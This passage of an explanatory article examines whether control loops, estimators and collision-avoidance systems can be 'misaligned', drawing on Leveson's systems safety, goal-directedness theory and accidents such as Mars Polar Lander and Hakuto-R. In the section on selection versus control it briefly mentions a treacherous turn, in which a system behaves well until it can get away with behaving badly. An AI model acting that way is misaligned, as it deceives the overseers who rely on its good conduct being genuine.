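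Chin and colleagues weaken these distinctions themselves by saying that, from the point of view of the whole system, a part that makes suboptimal decisions can be said to have misaligned goals. Read literally, that would include the setpoint of 63 meters. They also describe the loss of the space shuttle Challenger both as a lack of capacity, because a rubber seal could not cope with the cold, and as a conflict between the goals of launching quickly and launching safely. They find both descriptions useful because each suggests a different way to prevent the accident. But "misaligned" can then describe almost any failure after the fact, which is the catch-all that Großmann warned about.

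They list the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, for example, as goal misalignment, but it happened because a ground software file used in trajectory models was not in metric units. An engineer who knows that the file used the wrong units already knows what to fix, and learns nothing more from hearing the loss called goal misalignment.

The objection is therefore mostly right about single setpoints. "Specification error" describes the 45-meter case just as well, and engineers can tell from it which document to correct. "Misaligned" is more useful for the two loops over the plateau, because each requirement looks reasonable on its own. Reviewers would find the conflict if they checked, for every pair of loops, whether pursuing one target could jeopardize the other. This is manageable because five loops make only ten pairs, but it would miss a conflict that appears only when three loops require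 thrust at once.

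## The view that safety and alignment belong to the whole system

A third group of writers asks what the whole drone must never do before looking at any control loop's target. The main advocate of this view is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who argues that a part considered alone is neither safe nor unsafe. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, have made a similar argument about alignment.

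### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the traditional approach to making machines safer, which is to make their parts less likely to fail, confuses reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability in isolation, but cannot say whether it is safe without information about the plant around it. Similarly, the safety of an altitude loop depends on the route.

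Leveson therefore distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts stop meeting their requirements, as when a propeller breaks. In a component interaction accident, every part may meet its requirements, but the combination still causes a loss. The drone over the plateau would have this second kind of accident if its two altitude loops made it sink into the trees. If each loop met its specification on every flight, the probability that neither failed would be 1 × 1 = 1, so a reliability calculation would not predict the collision.

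*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor when an unforeseen chemical reaction produced gas. The liquid in a connected vessel rose too high. To keep it out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, an automatic system closed the route there, which also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The protective equipment had worked as designed, but the design was flawed.

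### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts with safety constraints, which are limits on the system's behavior. A controller, either a person or a machine, issues commands based on a process model, its internal representation of what it controls. Feedback from sensors updates this model. Accidents happen when the controls do not enforce a safety constraint, often because the process model no longer matches reality.

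One constraint for a drone is that it must not tilt so far that it can't stay up. At a tilt of θ, only T cos θ of the thrust T acts upward. If the motors can produce thrust of at most twice the drone's weight, they can hold it up only while cos θ is at least 1/2, or up to a tilt of 60 degrees. The attitude loop helps enforce this limit. Its process model is the estimated attitude plus the assumptions about weight and motors that an engineer built into its gains.

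Leveson also applies the model to engineers, managers and regulators, who are controllers too and can have wrong process models or poor feedback. For the drone at 45 meters, an investigator using Leveson's approach would ask which controls should have kept it clear of the trees and why they did not. The answer may involve an outdated map, a careless review or a missing report of an earlier near miss.

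### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance is called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw the system's control loops. They look for commands that could lead to a hazard, then work out what could cause those commands. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the table shows each one for the rotation-rate command from the attitude loop.

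| How the command is unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A gust leaves the drone tilted by 30 degrees and tipping at 40 degrees per second. Without a correction, it reaches 60 degrees in 0.75 seconds. | The attitude estimate has frozen at level. |
| Given when it is unsafe | The drone has landed on a sloping doorstep with its propellers turning. The loop commands a rotation toward level, and the drone pivots on its uphill feet and flips over. | The loop receives no signal that the drone has landed. |
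| Wrong timing or order | The drone rocks to one side and back every half second. A correction that arrives a quarter of a second late pushes it further over. | The processor is overloaded. |
| Wrong duration | The loop commands 100 degrees per second to reach a tilt of 22 degrees, which should take 0.22 seconds. The command lasts 0.6 seconds, and the drone reaches 60 degrees. | The attitude loop stalls, and the rate loop keeps following its last command. |

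Banik and colleagues used STPA in 2025 to find unsafe commands in a drone that takes off and lands using a camera, according to a list of publications from MIT.

On the doorstep, the attitude loop does what would be correct in the air, so testing it against its specification would not reveal the problem. Engineers could switch off the loop whenever the drone's software registers a landing, but a false landing signal in mid-air would then leave the drone without stabilization. Two of Amazon's MK30 drones fell in Oregon after such a signal, and NASA probably lost a spacecraft in a similar way 25 years earlier.

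### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, investigated and concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the descent engines had probably shut down too early.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and registered a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. But the sensors could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 meters above the surface. In ground tests these signals typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain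 to produce two positive readings.

The software stored this result and did not clear it. At 40 meters, when it was due to start using the touchdown data, it checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that were still signaling contact. The legs had stopped moving by then, so the sensors passed. The software then acted on the touchdown it had stored at 1,500 meters and cut the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 meters per second, and gravity on Mars is about 3.7 meters per second squared, so it would have hit the ground at

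√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 meters per second

or about 50 miles per hour.

Leveson uses the loss as an example of a component interaction accident. The legs were working normally when they produced the false signals, and the software met its requirements. But the software's process model showed the lander on the ground when it was still 40 meters up.

The investigation complicates the claim that no component failed. The requirements for the whole lander ruled out using touchdown data until the lander was close to the surface, but the software designers' requirements omitted this restriction. The software therefore met its specification but not the system's. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) identifies the underlying cause as "inadequate software design and systems test." Leveson judges failure by a part's specified requirements, so she does not count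 the software as failed. Avižienis and colleagues judge it by the function the part has to perform, so they would probably count the software as failed. Either way, a backup computer running the same software would also have cut the engines.

Engineers had several chances to find the problem. A leg test in June 1997 revealed the false signals, but the engineers who reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later did not consider them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent. In 1998, a test of the lander did not reveal the problem because an error in a drawing had led technicians to wire the sensors incorrectly. They corrected the wiring but did not unfold the legs again. Before the landing, a team of JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. Engineers later fixed the code for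 the next lander by adding one line that cleared the stored result.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could not rule out other causes. JPL nevertheless had "little doubt" about the probable cause. NASA concluded more cautiously that an early shutdown was almost certain if the lander had reached the final, engine-powered part of its descent. Engineers unfolded the next lander's legs twice at Mars-like temperatures, and both times at least one leg produced a signal that would have shut the engines down.

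### From safety to alignment

In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) apply a systems approach to value alignment, which they define as achieving a system's objectives while respecting society's broader values. They study decision pipelines, their term for systems in which people and software make a series of connected decisions.

In one example, a child welfare service introduced an algorithm to flag high-risk cases. It was more accurate than the existing process, but caseworkers overrode it more often than was justified, for reasons that researchers were still investigating. A simple calculation shows how this could make decisions worse. Suppose each case has two possible decisions, the old process is right 75 percent of the time, and the algorithm is right 85 percent of the time. If caseworkers reverse 30 percent of its recommendations at random, the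 share of correct decisions is

0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64

or 64 percent, which is lower than before.

Their other example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police discover more crime in the places they patrol, so if the software sends more patrols to places with more recorded crime, a small initial difference can keep growing. Simulations have shown this can happen even when the algorithm itself seems fair. The cause is earlier in the pipeline, in how police collected the data.

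Osoba and colleagues conclude that "perfectly aligned individual artifacts are not the goal" and that the aim should be a fair or just system. Their claim is weaker than Leveson's because they still see value in auditing individual tools and do not say that calling a tool aligned is meaningless. Their child welfare example depends on human discretion, which has no close equivalent inside a drone, since a mixer cannot judge a torque command from the attitude loop to be unreliable and reject it. Their policing example is closer to low-level control because in both, one part's output can affect the data it later receives.

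### Giving requirements to the parts

The main objection to the systems view is practical, because engineers could not divide up the work if safety belonged only to the whole system. A supplier building an altitude loop needs requirements to design and test against, and "keep the drone safe" is too vague.

Leveson replies that engineers should start with the system's hazards, turn them into constraints, and assign more specific constraints to the parts. In her example, a chemical reactor must stay below a certain temperature. The designers decide to cool it with a condenser, so water must flow through the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If software operates the valves, it must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. The designers derive this software requirement from the temperature limit, even though it refers only to valves.

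The same method works for the drone. Suppose it must stay at least 5 meters above 50-meter trees. If the altimeter may be wrong by up to 3 meters and the altitude loop may stray up to 2 meters from its setpoint, the planner must set a height of at least

50 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 60 meters

Engineers can now test each part separately. If the drone flies at 45 meters because the altimeter is biased or the setpoint is too low, the tests will show that the fault is in the altimeter or the planner, not the altitude loop.

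This answers the practical objection but limits Leveson's claim. Once engineers have analyzed the whole system, they can say that a particular part violates a safety requirement. That judgment still depends on the rest of the system. If someone fits an altimeter with a possible error of 6 meters, the planner's minimum height rises to 63 meters, although the planner has not changed. Engineers can record such dependencies in contracts between components, but only if they know about them.

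### Hindsight and prediction

Critics could also object that, after any accident, investigators can find a constraint that someone should have enforced. "Inadequate control" would then be as much of a catch-all as "misalignment." The best answer would be evidence that, before any accident, analysts using STPA find hazards that analysts using other methods miss.

Leveson cites a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a fertilizer plant that had suffered a hydrogen fire. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had analyzed it with HAZOP, a standard method for finding deviations from normal operation. The team produced 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to the fire. Another team, with less than half the people and less than half the time, later analyzed the same design using STPA. They didn't know about the fire, but they identified its causes.

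This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one plant, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the study, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. Leveson says scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. In 2026 she presented her model, STAMP, as an extension of older ideas about accidents, not a replacement, and allowed that the industry may adopt something else.

STPA can be useful without predicting every accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents without foreseeing each one, and can also limit the damage. A ship can carry lifeboats even if its designers have not thought of every way it could sink.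 A parachute could similarly protect people below a falling drone, but its trigger would be another controller that could act on a false signal.

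## Does a feedback controller have a goal of its own?

The narrow and wide views of misalignment differ partly over what counts as having a goal. If an altitude loop has no goal, it isn't trying to do anything, so intent alignment does not apply to it. Chin and colleagues count even a thermostat as having a goal, so they can call a part with a bad target misaligned. Leveson's approach applies either way, because a command can violate a safety constraint even if the controller that issued it has no goal.

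### Goals as internal search

Hubinger and colleagues look for goals in a system's internal workings. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. In their terms, only an optimizer pursues a goal. Other systems have at most a purpose, which is what someone or something else optimized them to do. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably because its designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself runs no search.

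The altitude loop is not an optimizer either. It stores a setpoint of 60 meters, so it represents a target, but it never compares options. When it commands a climb at 3 meters per second, it does not check whether 2 or 4 would be better. If there was a search, the engineer did it by trying out different gains.

Some low-level controllers do search. A model predictive controller contains a model of the machine and an explicit objective function. At each step it searches for the sequence of future commands that best satisfies the objective, issues the first command, and repeats the search. For a simple enough machine and objective, it can issue exactly the same commands as a one-line feedback rule. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behavior, so they accept that two drones could fly identically even though only one contains an optimizer.

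### Selection and control

The AI researcher Abram Demski thought this definition left out too much. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process, such as a program tuning a controller in simulation, can try many options, get feedback on each, and output the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, and each command affects both the outcome and the choices that remain.

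Demski arranges several examples in order:

- A bottle cap does its job without meaningful sensors or actuators.
- A thermostat senses a temperature and corrects it.
- A plant resembles a very complex thermostat, with no target written down anywhere inside it.
- A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by formulas instead of searching.
- A chess program controls the course of a game by searching through possible moves.

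The altitude loop belongs with the thermostat. Only the chess program clearly fits the search-based definition. Demski thinks systems become "agent-like" somewhere before that point, but he doesn't say where.

Demski also suggests that a powerful control process without internal search might still produce severe misalignment, though not through a planned treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. He adds that researchers do not yet understand such systems well enough to be confident. Some early heat-seeking missiles support a modest version of the claim, because they could lock onto the sun and steer competently toward the wrong target without searching through any plans. But they were much less powerful than the systems Demski had in mind, and "violated assumption" also describes their failure well.

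The distinction between selection and control does not divide machines neatly. An altitude loop is a control process in flight, but a selection process on the ground may have set its gains. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system, though he says he is still somewhat confused about them.

### Reading a goal off a control law

We can also ask which objective a controller's behavior serves best. Control engineers normally choose a cost function and calculate the control law that minimizes it. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, describes the reverse task of finding every cost function that a given control law minimizes. He hoped this would separate laws that are optimal in some sense from laws that are not.

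A machine with one deviation x shows how this works. For example, x could be the angle between an aircraft's nose and its target direction. Suppose

dx/dt = ax + bu

where u is the command, b is how strongly the command acts, and a is how fast the deviation grows on its own. The controller is u = −kx, with gain k. A candidate goal is to minimize the total, over the whole flight, of

qx² + ru²

where q is the price of deviation and r, which is positive, is the price of effort. The task is to find the prices that make k the best gain.

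Add the rate of change of px² to this cost, where p is a constant. For any controller that eventually brings x to zero, this changes the total by the same amount, −p times the square of the starting deviation, so it does not affect which controller is best. The rate of change is 2px(ax + bu), which makes the new cost

(q + 2ap)x² + 2pbxu + ru²

This equals r(u + kx)² if

pb = rk and q + 2ap = rk²

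A square is never negative, and this one is zero exactly when u = −kx, so no other controller can do better. Eliminating p gives

q/r = k(k − 2a/b)

For the drone's altitude loop, the command is a climb speed, so a = 0, b = 1 and q/r = k². A gain of 1 minimizes x² + u², which penalizes being one meter off target as much as climbing at one meter per second. Every positive gain is optimal for some ratio q/r.

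An unstable machine is a more revealing example. With a = b = 1, the deviation grows unless the controller counteracts it, as in a tail-heavy aircraft whose nose keeps swinging away.

| Gain k | Effect on the deviation | q/r that makes the gain optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | It keeps growing | None |
| 1.5 | It dies out | −0.75 |
| 2 | It dies out faster | 0 |
| 3 | It dies out faster still | 3 |

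A gain of 3 is optimal for the cost 3x² + u², which represents the sensible goal of keeping the nose on target without too much control effort. A gain of 1.5 also stabilizes the aircraft, but it would be optimal only for the cost −0.75x² + u², which decreases as the nose moves away from the target. So if the weight on x² cannot be negative, some working controllers are not optimal for any cost of this form.

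Kalman posed this inverse problem in general terms in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). He found explicit conditions under which a given control law is optimal. His analysis assumed a linear machine with constant properties, one control variable, and a quadratic cost with constant coefficients.

The answer changes if any cost is allowed. The cost (u + kx)² is zero whenever the controller follows its own rule, u = −kx, so every gain k is optimal for some cost of this form. Even a gain of 0.5, which lets the aircraft tumble, is optimal for (u + 0.5x)². Expanding the square gives a cross term, 2kxu, which depends on the deviation and the command together. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost with a cross term. If the cost can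 also depend on how fast the command changes, their result extends to sufficiently smooth linear controllers with memory, such as one that adds up past error.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the same problem in AI. They call the objective that a system appears to optimize its behavioral objective. Even a brick arguably has one, which scores 1 if the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. They consider it neither interesting nor useful to know that the brick optimizes this objective.

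The empty goal can be hard to distinguish from the sensible one. With a gain of 3, the sensible cost 3x² + u² and the empty cost (u + 3x)² differ only by the rate of change of 3x². They therefore rank all controllers that bring the deviation to zero in the same order, and no number of flights in the same aircraft could show which one the controller "really" minimizes. The two costs lead to different gains only if the machine changes. If damage halves the effect of each command, so that b = 0.5, the gain that minimizes the sensible cost rises to about 4.65, while the gain that minimizes the empty one stays at 3.

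Saying that a controller has a goal is therefore informative only if someone has restricted the possible goals in advance. Without restrictions, the claim is true of any linear controller, including one that crashes the aircraft. It can be false once cross terms and negative weights are ruled out.

### Bad goals and bad planning

If we drop the assumption that the controller is good at achieving its goal, its behavior reveals even less about that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behavior as the product of a reward, which describes what an agent prefers, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. They show that any reward can produce any behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior.

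A drone flying at 45 meters could therefore be competently aiming for 45 or incompetently aiming for 60. It could also be trying to avoid 45 meters with a planner that always picks the worst available action. Observing more flights would not distinguish these cases, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest pairs of planner and reward include empty ones, such as a reward for doing whatever the agent does. Reversing both the planner and the reward also explains the behavior, with opposite preferences and about the same complexity. An observer needs extra assumptions about what the agent values or how it plans, and cannot get them from behavior alone.

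People's planning is hard to inspect, but engineers can read an altitude loop's code and requirements. If the code contains a setpoint of 45 and the requirements specify 60, they know that someone entered the wrong number. They learn this from reading the documents rather than from watching the drone.

### Dennett's thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judges whether something has a goal by whether it is useful to treat it as having one. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance is to predict from its materials and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent and work out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett applies the intentional stance to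 a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

Dennett counts anything whose behavior this method predicts "reliably and voluminously" as a true believer. He still holds that whether something has beliefs is an objective matter. In a passage quoted in *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University course page, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss real patterns in human behavior if they never treated people as having beliefs.

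Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts much of this but wants to exclude thermostats. He proposes a unity condition, which allows talk of beliefs and desires only when it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one response explain this behavior, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Saying this does add something for an animal that chases, digs or waits depending on the situation, because these behaviors are united by their tendency to bring food.

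The altitude loop resembles the sea creature. A single formula determines its command in every situation, so "it wants to be at 60 meters" is only a shorter way to state the formula. The whole drone comes closer to meeting the condition if it can wait out a gale, fly around a crane or return to recharge before completing a delivery. Bennett treats meeting the condition as a matter of degree, with some things not meeting it at all.

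### Tests of goal-directedness

Researchers have since turned ideas like these into formal tests, and the tests disagree about simple controllers.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's idea. They score a system by how much better an observer can predict its decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal, compared with guessing at random. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, its score is

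0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

An altitude controller that can only climb or descend, and always moves the drone toward 60 meters, also scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A controller wired backwards, which always moves the drone away from 60 meters, would get the same score, because the measure does not distinguish reliably pursuing a target from reliably avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign would fix this.

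The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. In one small experiment on a grid, the policy was optimal for every size of goal area, but its score for the stated goal fell as the area grew and the task became easier. Similarly, holding 60 meters in gusty weather is better evidence of a target than staying somewhere between 0 and 120 meters.

The empty-goal problem also arises here. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness can get the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals only in terms of chosen variables, such as the drone's height, and excluding the system's actions, such as its thrust. This is another way of restricting the possible goals in advance.

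*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions had different effects and they had a chance to learn this. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. An installed thermostat is not an agent either, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

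This test distinguishes the two cost functions in the aircraft example. When each command has half its former effect, the installed controller keeps its gain of 3, while an engineer who still wants to minimize 3x² + u² raises it to 4.65. The sensible goal therefore belongs to the engineer and controller together. This suggests a compromise between the narrow and wide views, in which an altitude loop has a goal only in the sense that someone designed it to serve one. If that goal is wrong, it is usually best corrected in the design.

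Several other definitions of agency exclude fixed controllers. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires an agent to generate its policy, which rules out software with a fixed one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats a thermostat's setpoint as a minimal mandate, but does not count the thermostat as an agent because it only compares temperatures and cannot judge how much a situation matters. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) excludes thermostats because they only react and cannot evaluate alternatives.

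### Can any test be objective?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that more careful definitions will settle the matter. Agency is commonly said to require that a system have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its circumstances. They argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a choice the observer makes beforehand. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

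For the drone with the biased altimeter, it is accurate to say either that the altitude loop holds its input at 60 meters or that the loop and altimeter together hold a true height of 45 meters. The system's target therefore depends on whether its boundary includes the altimeter.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their objections is that the same behavior may fit goals at different levels of detail. A mouse's behavior in one maze, for example, may fit the goal of getting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. Another is that modeling several agents becomes computationally intractable when each responds to the others.

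The two altitude loops over the plateau show a simple version of the second problem. The drone settles at a height between their two targets, so an observer who saw only this height would probably infer a target that neither loop has.

Despite these objections, some goal ascriptions are better than others. Engineers can test one by adding 15 meters to the altimeter reading. If the drone descends by 15 meters, its loop is tracking the reading rather than the true height. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like this might separate true goals from goals that merely fit past behavior, a distinction that matters even more for trained controllers in unfamiliar conditions. The result depends on which variables the engineers chose to compare, but the drone's response can still show that the goal they ascribed to it is wrong.

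### ACAS X: an explicit objective at design time

The ACAS X family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems has an explicit objective. ACAS X was developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers wrote down a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties. The penalty for a near collision is very large. Alerts and changes of instruction have much smaller penalties, which are included because unnecessary alerts distract pilots and can make them trust the system less.

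A computer then works backward from possible near collisions to calculate the expected penalty for each instruction in each situation, and stores the results in a large table. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft, looks up the penalties for that situation, and issues the instruction with the lowest expected penalty, which is usually to do nothing.

As an invented example, suppose a near collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.001. If the chance of a near collision is 0.0005 without an alert and 0.0001 with one, the expected penalties are 0.0005 and 0.0011, so the system issues no alert. If the chances are 0.02 and 0.002, the expected penalties are 0.02 and 0.003, so it issues an alert to climb.

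At design time, this process clearly meets the search-based definition, because a program searches for the best instructions using an explicit objective. The deployed part is harder to classify. It chooses the lowest of a few stored numbers, which could count as a very small search, but those numbers are already totals, so it no longer needs the separate penalties for collisions and alerts. If pilots began responding more slowly than they do in the model, its advice would stay the same until the designers recalculated the table.

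If the designers had set the penalty for an alert too high, the system would stay silent when it should warn the pilot. The lookup would still work correctly, so testing it against the table would not reveal the problem. This would be an outer alignment failure in an almost literal sense, since the written objective would not match what people wanted. Engineers would call it a specification error and would know to lower the penalty.

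## Navigation and sensor fusion: when the estimate is wrong

A drone's state estimator could be misaligned even though it issues no commands. Most estimators have an explicit objective, accuracy, but engineers add protective rules that can make the estimates less accurate. Wrong estimates led to the crashes of landers on Mars in 2016 and on the Moon in 2023, though in both cases the instrument that measured the distance to the ground was working correctly.

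### The Kalman filter in one dimension

Most navigation systems, like PX4, use some form of Kalman filter. As *A new framework for nonlinear Kalman filters* (2024) explains, the filter combines its model of the machine with sensor readings in the way that minimizes the mean squared error of the estimate.

Suppose a filter tracks only a drone's altitude. It stores an estimate x and a variance P, which is the square of the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Each cycle has three steps:

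1. Predict: the filter moves x forward using the model and adds an amount Q to P, because the model is imperfect.
2. Compare: it subtracts x from the sensor reading z.
3. Correct: it moves x part of the way toward the reading and reduces P.

The correction is

x<sub>new</sub> = x + K(z − x) and P<sub>new</sub> = (1 − K)P, with K = P/(P + R)

where R is the variance of the sensor's error and K is the gain. If the prediction is 58 meters with a standard deviation of 2, and the altimeter reads 61 meters with a standard deviation of 1, then P = 4, R = 1 and K = 0.8. The new estimate is 60.4 meters, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is better than either source alone.

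A filter with any other gain would do worse on average. The expected squared error after a correction is

(1 − K)²P + K²R

which is smallest when K = P/(P + R). This holds only if the errors in the prediction and the reading average zero and are unrelated, and if P and R are correct. In this basic filter, the values of the readings never enter the calculation of P, so P can be small while the estimate is badly wrong.

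*Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), a US Navy weapons center's guide for safety engineers, demonstrates this with a filter whose model assumed a stationary vehicle. The filter was given readings from a vehicle that moved about 2 feet in 20 seconds. With Q set to 0.001, the estimate changed smoothly but drifted away from the true position. With Q set to 1, the estimate followed the noisy readings so closely that the filter was of little use.

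### An accurate estimate can still be the wrong one

An altitude filter with a lower mean squared error can be more likely to fly a delivery drone into trees. Suppose one filter is wrong by 2 meters on every flight, while another is exact on 999 flights out of 1,000 and reads 50 meters too high on the other. The second has the lower mean squared error, at 2.5 square meters compared with 4. With a setpoint of 60 meters, however, the first filter keeps the drone between 58 and 62 meters, above 50-meter trees, while the second sends it down to 10 meters once every 1,000 flights.

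Squared error is also the same for an estimate 5 meters too high as for one 5 meters too low, although only the first brings the drone closer to the trees. The few meters of margin in the planned height cover ordinary errors, but not an error of 50 meters.

### Rejecting surprising readings

Designers often protect a filter from failed sensors with a gate, a test that rejects readings too far from the prediction. Accepting a false reading can be very dangerous, as bad angle-of-attack data has shown in aircraft. The expected spread of the difference z − x is √(P + R), so a 3-sigma gate rejects a reading if

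|z − x| > 3√(P + R)

If the model and variances are right, this rejects only about 0.27 percent of valid readings. After a rejection, the filter skips the correction and continues from its prediction.

In an invented example, a lander's predicted altitude has a standard deviation of 100 meters and its altimeter has one of 10 meters, so P = 10,000, R = 100 and the gate extends about 301 meters either side of the prediction. The lander then crosses a cliff, and its true height above the ground jumps by 3,000 meters. The altimeter reading is correct, but it is about 30 sigma from the prediction, so the gate rejects it.

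The next reading is just as far out. Each skipped correction lets P grow, which slowly widens the gate, but P has to reach 999,900 before a 3,000-meter difference can pass. If P grows by 25 square meters a step, that takes

(999,900 − 10,000)/25 ≈ 39,600 steps

or 66 minutes at 10 steps a second. A filter that also tracks speed would usually recover sooner, because uncertainty about speed makes the position variance grow with the square of time. If the speed were uncertain by a steady 1 meter per second, the lockout would last about 17 minutes, which could still be too long for a landing.

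Cantone and Chirkis write that a filter in this condition rejects measurements "as though it has become smart" and has more confidence in its own extrapolations. The inequality above fully explains this behavior, though the comparison is apt. Cantone and Chirkis trace the behavior to a gate that is too narrow, a Q that is too small, or an incomplete model. In one of their experiments, a 1-sigma gate rejected six of ten valid readings.

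Tuning can make the problem worse. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Barak Or, 2025) shows that readings that pass a gate vary less than the full set, because the gate removes the extremes. For a single measurement, a 3-sigma gate reduces the variance of the differences between readings and predictions by about 2.7 percent, and a 2-sigma gate reduces it by about 23 percent. Engineers or software that estimate the noise level from accepted readings alone will therefore set it too low. This narrows the gate and makes the filter more likely to reject valid readings, even if its model is perfect.

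Removing the gate is not a good general solution. Most navigation filters are extended Kalman filters, which approximate curved relationships with straight lines, and a very large correction can make the approximation fail. The NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) therefore calls gating essential for these filters. It also reports that NASA has flown extended Kalman filters on well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions and many other missions without attributing a failure to one of these filters.

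### Hakuto-R

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, after the lander's software rejected correct altitude readings. The company explains the loss in *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023). The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometers at 00:40 Japan time on April 26, 2023, and was due to touch down about an hour later. According to SpaceNews's report on ispace's briefing, the altitude calculated from the motion sensors at first agreed with a laser rangefinder's readings.

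The lander then passed over the rim of Atlas Crater, a cliff about 3 kilometers high. The ground dropped away, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The reading differed from the estimate by more than the software allowed, so the software treated the rangefinder as faulty and blocked its data from then on.

The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 meter per second in an upright position. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 kilometers above the surface. It continued down slowly until it ran out of propellant, then fell. In the Moon's gravity of 1.62 meters per second squared, a fall from that height ends at

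√(2 × 1.62 × 5,000) ≈ 127 meters per second

which fits the reported impact speed of more than 100. The final error of 5 kilometers was larger than the cliff, and ispace's statement does not account for the other 2 kilometers. Drift in the uncorrected estimate may explain them.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the purpose of the rejection rule was "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure." The rule was reasonable for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. But ispace changed the site after completing the critical design review, a major check of the finished design, in February 2021. Ujiie said the change was meant to get the most benefit from the mission for the company and its customers.

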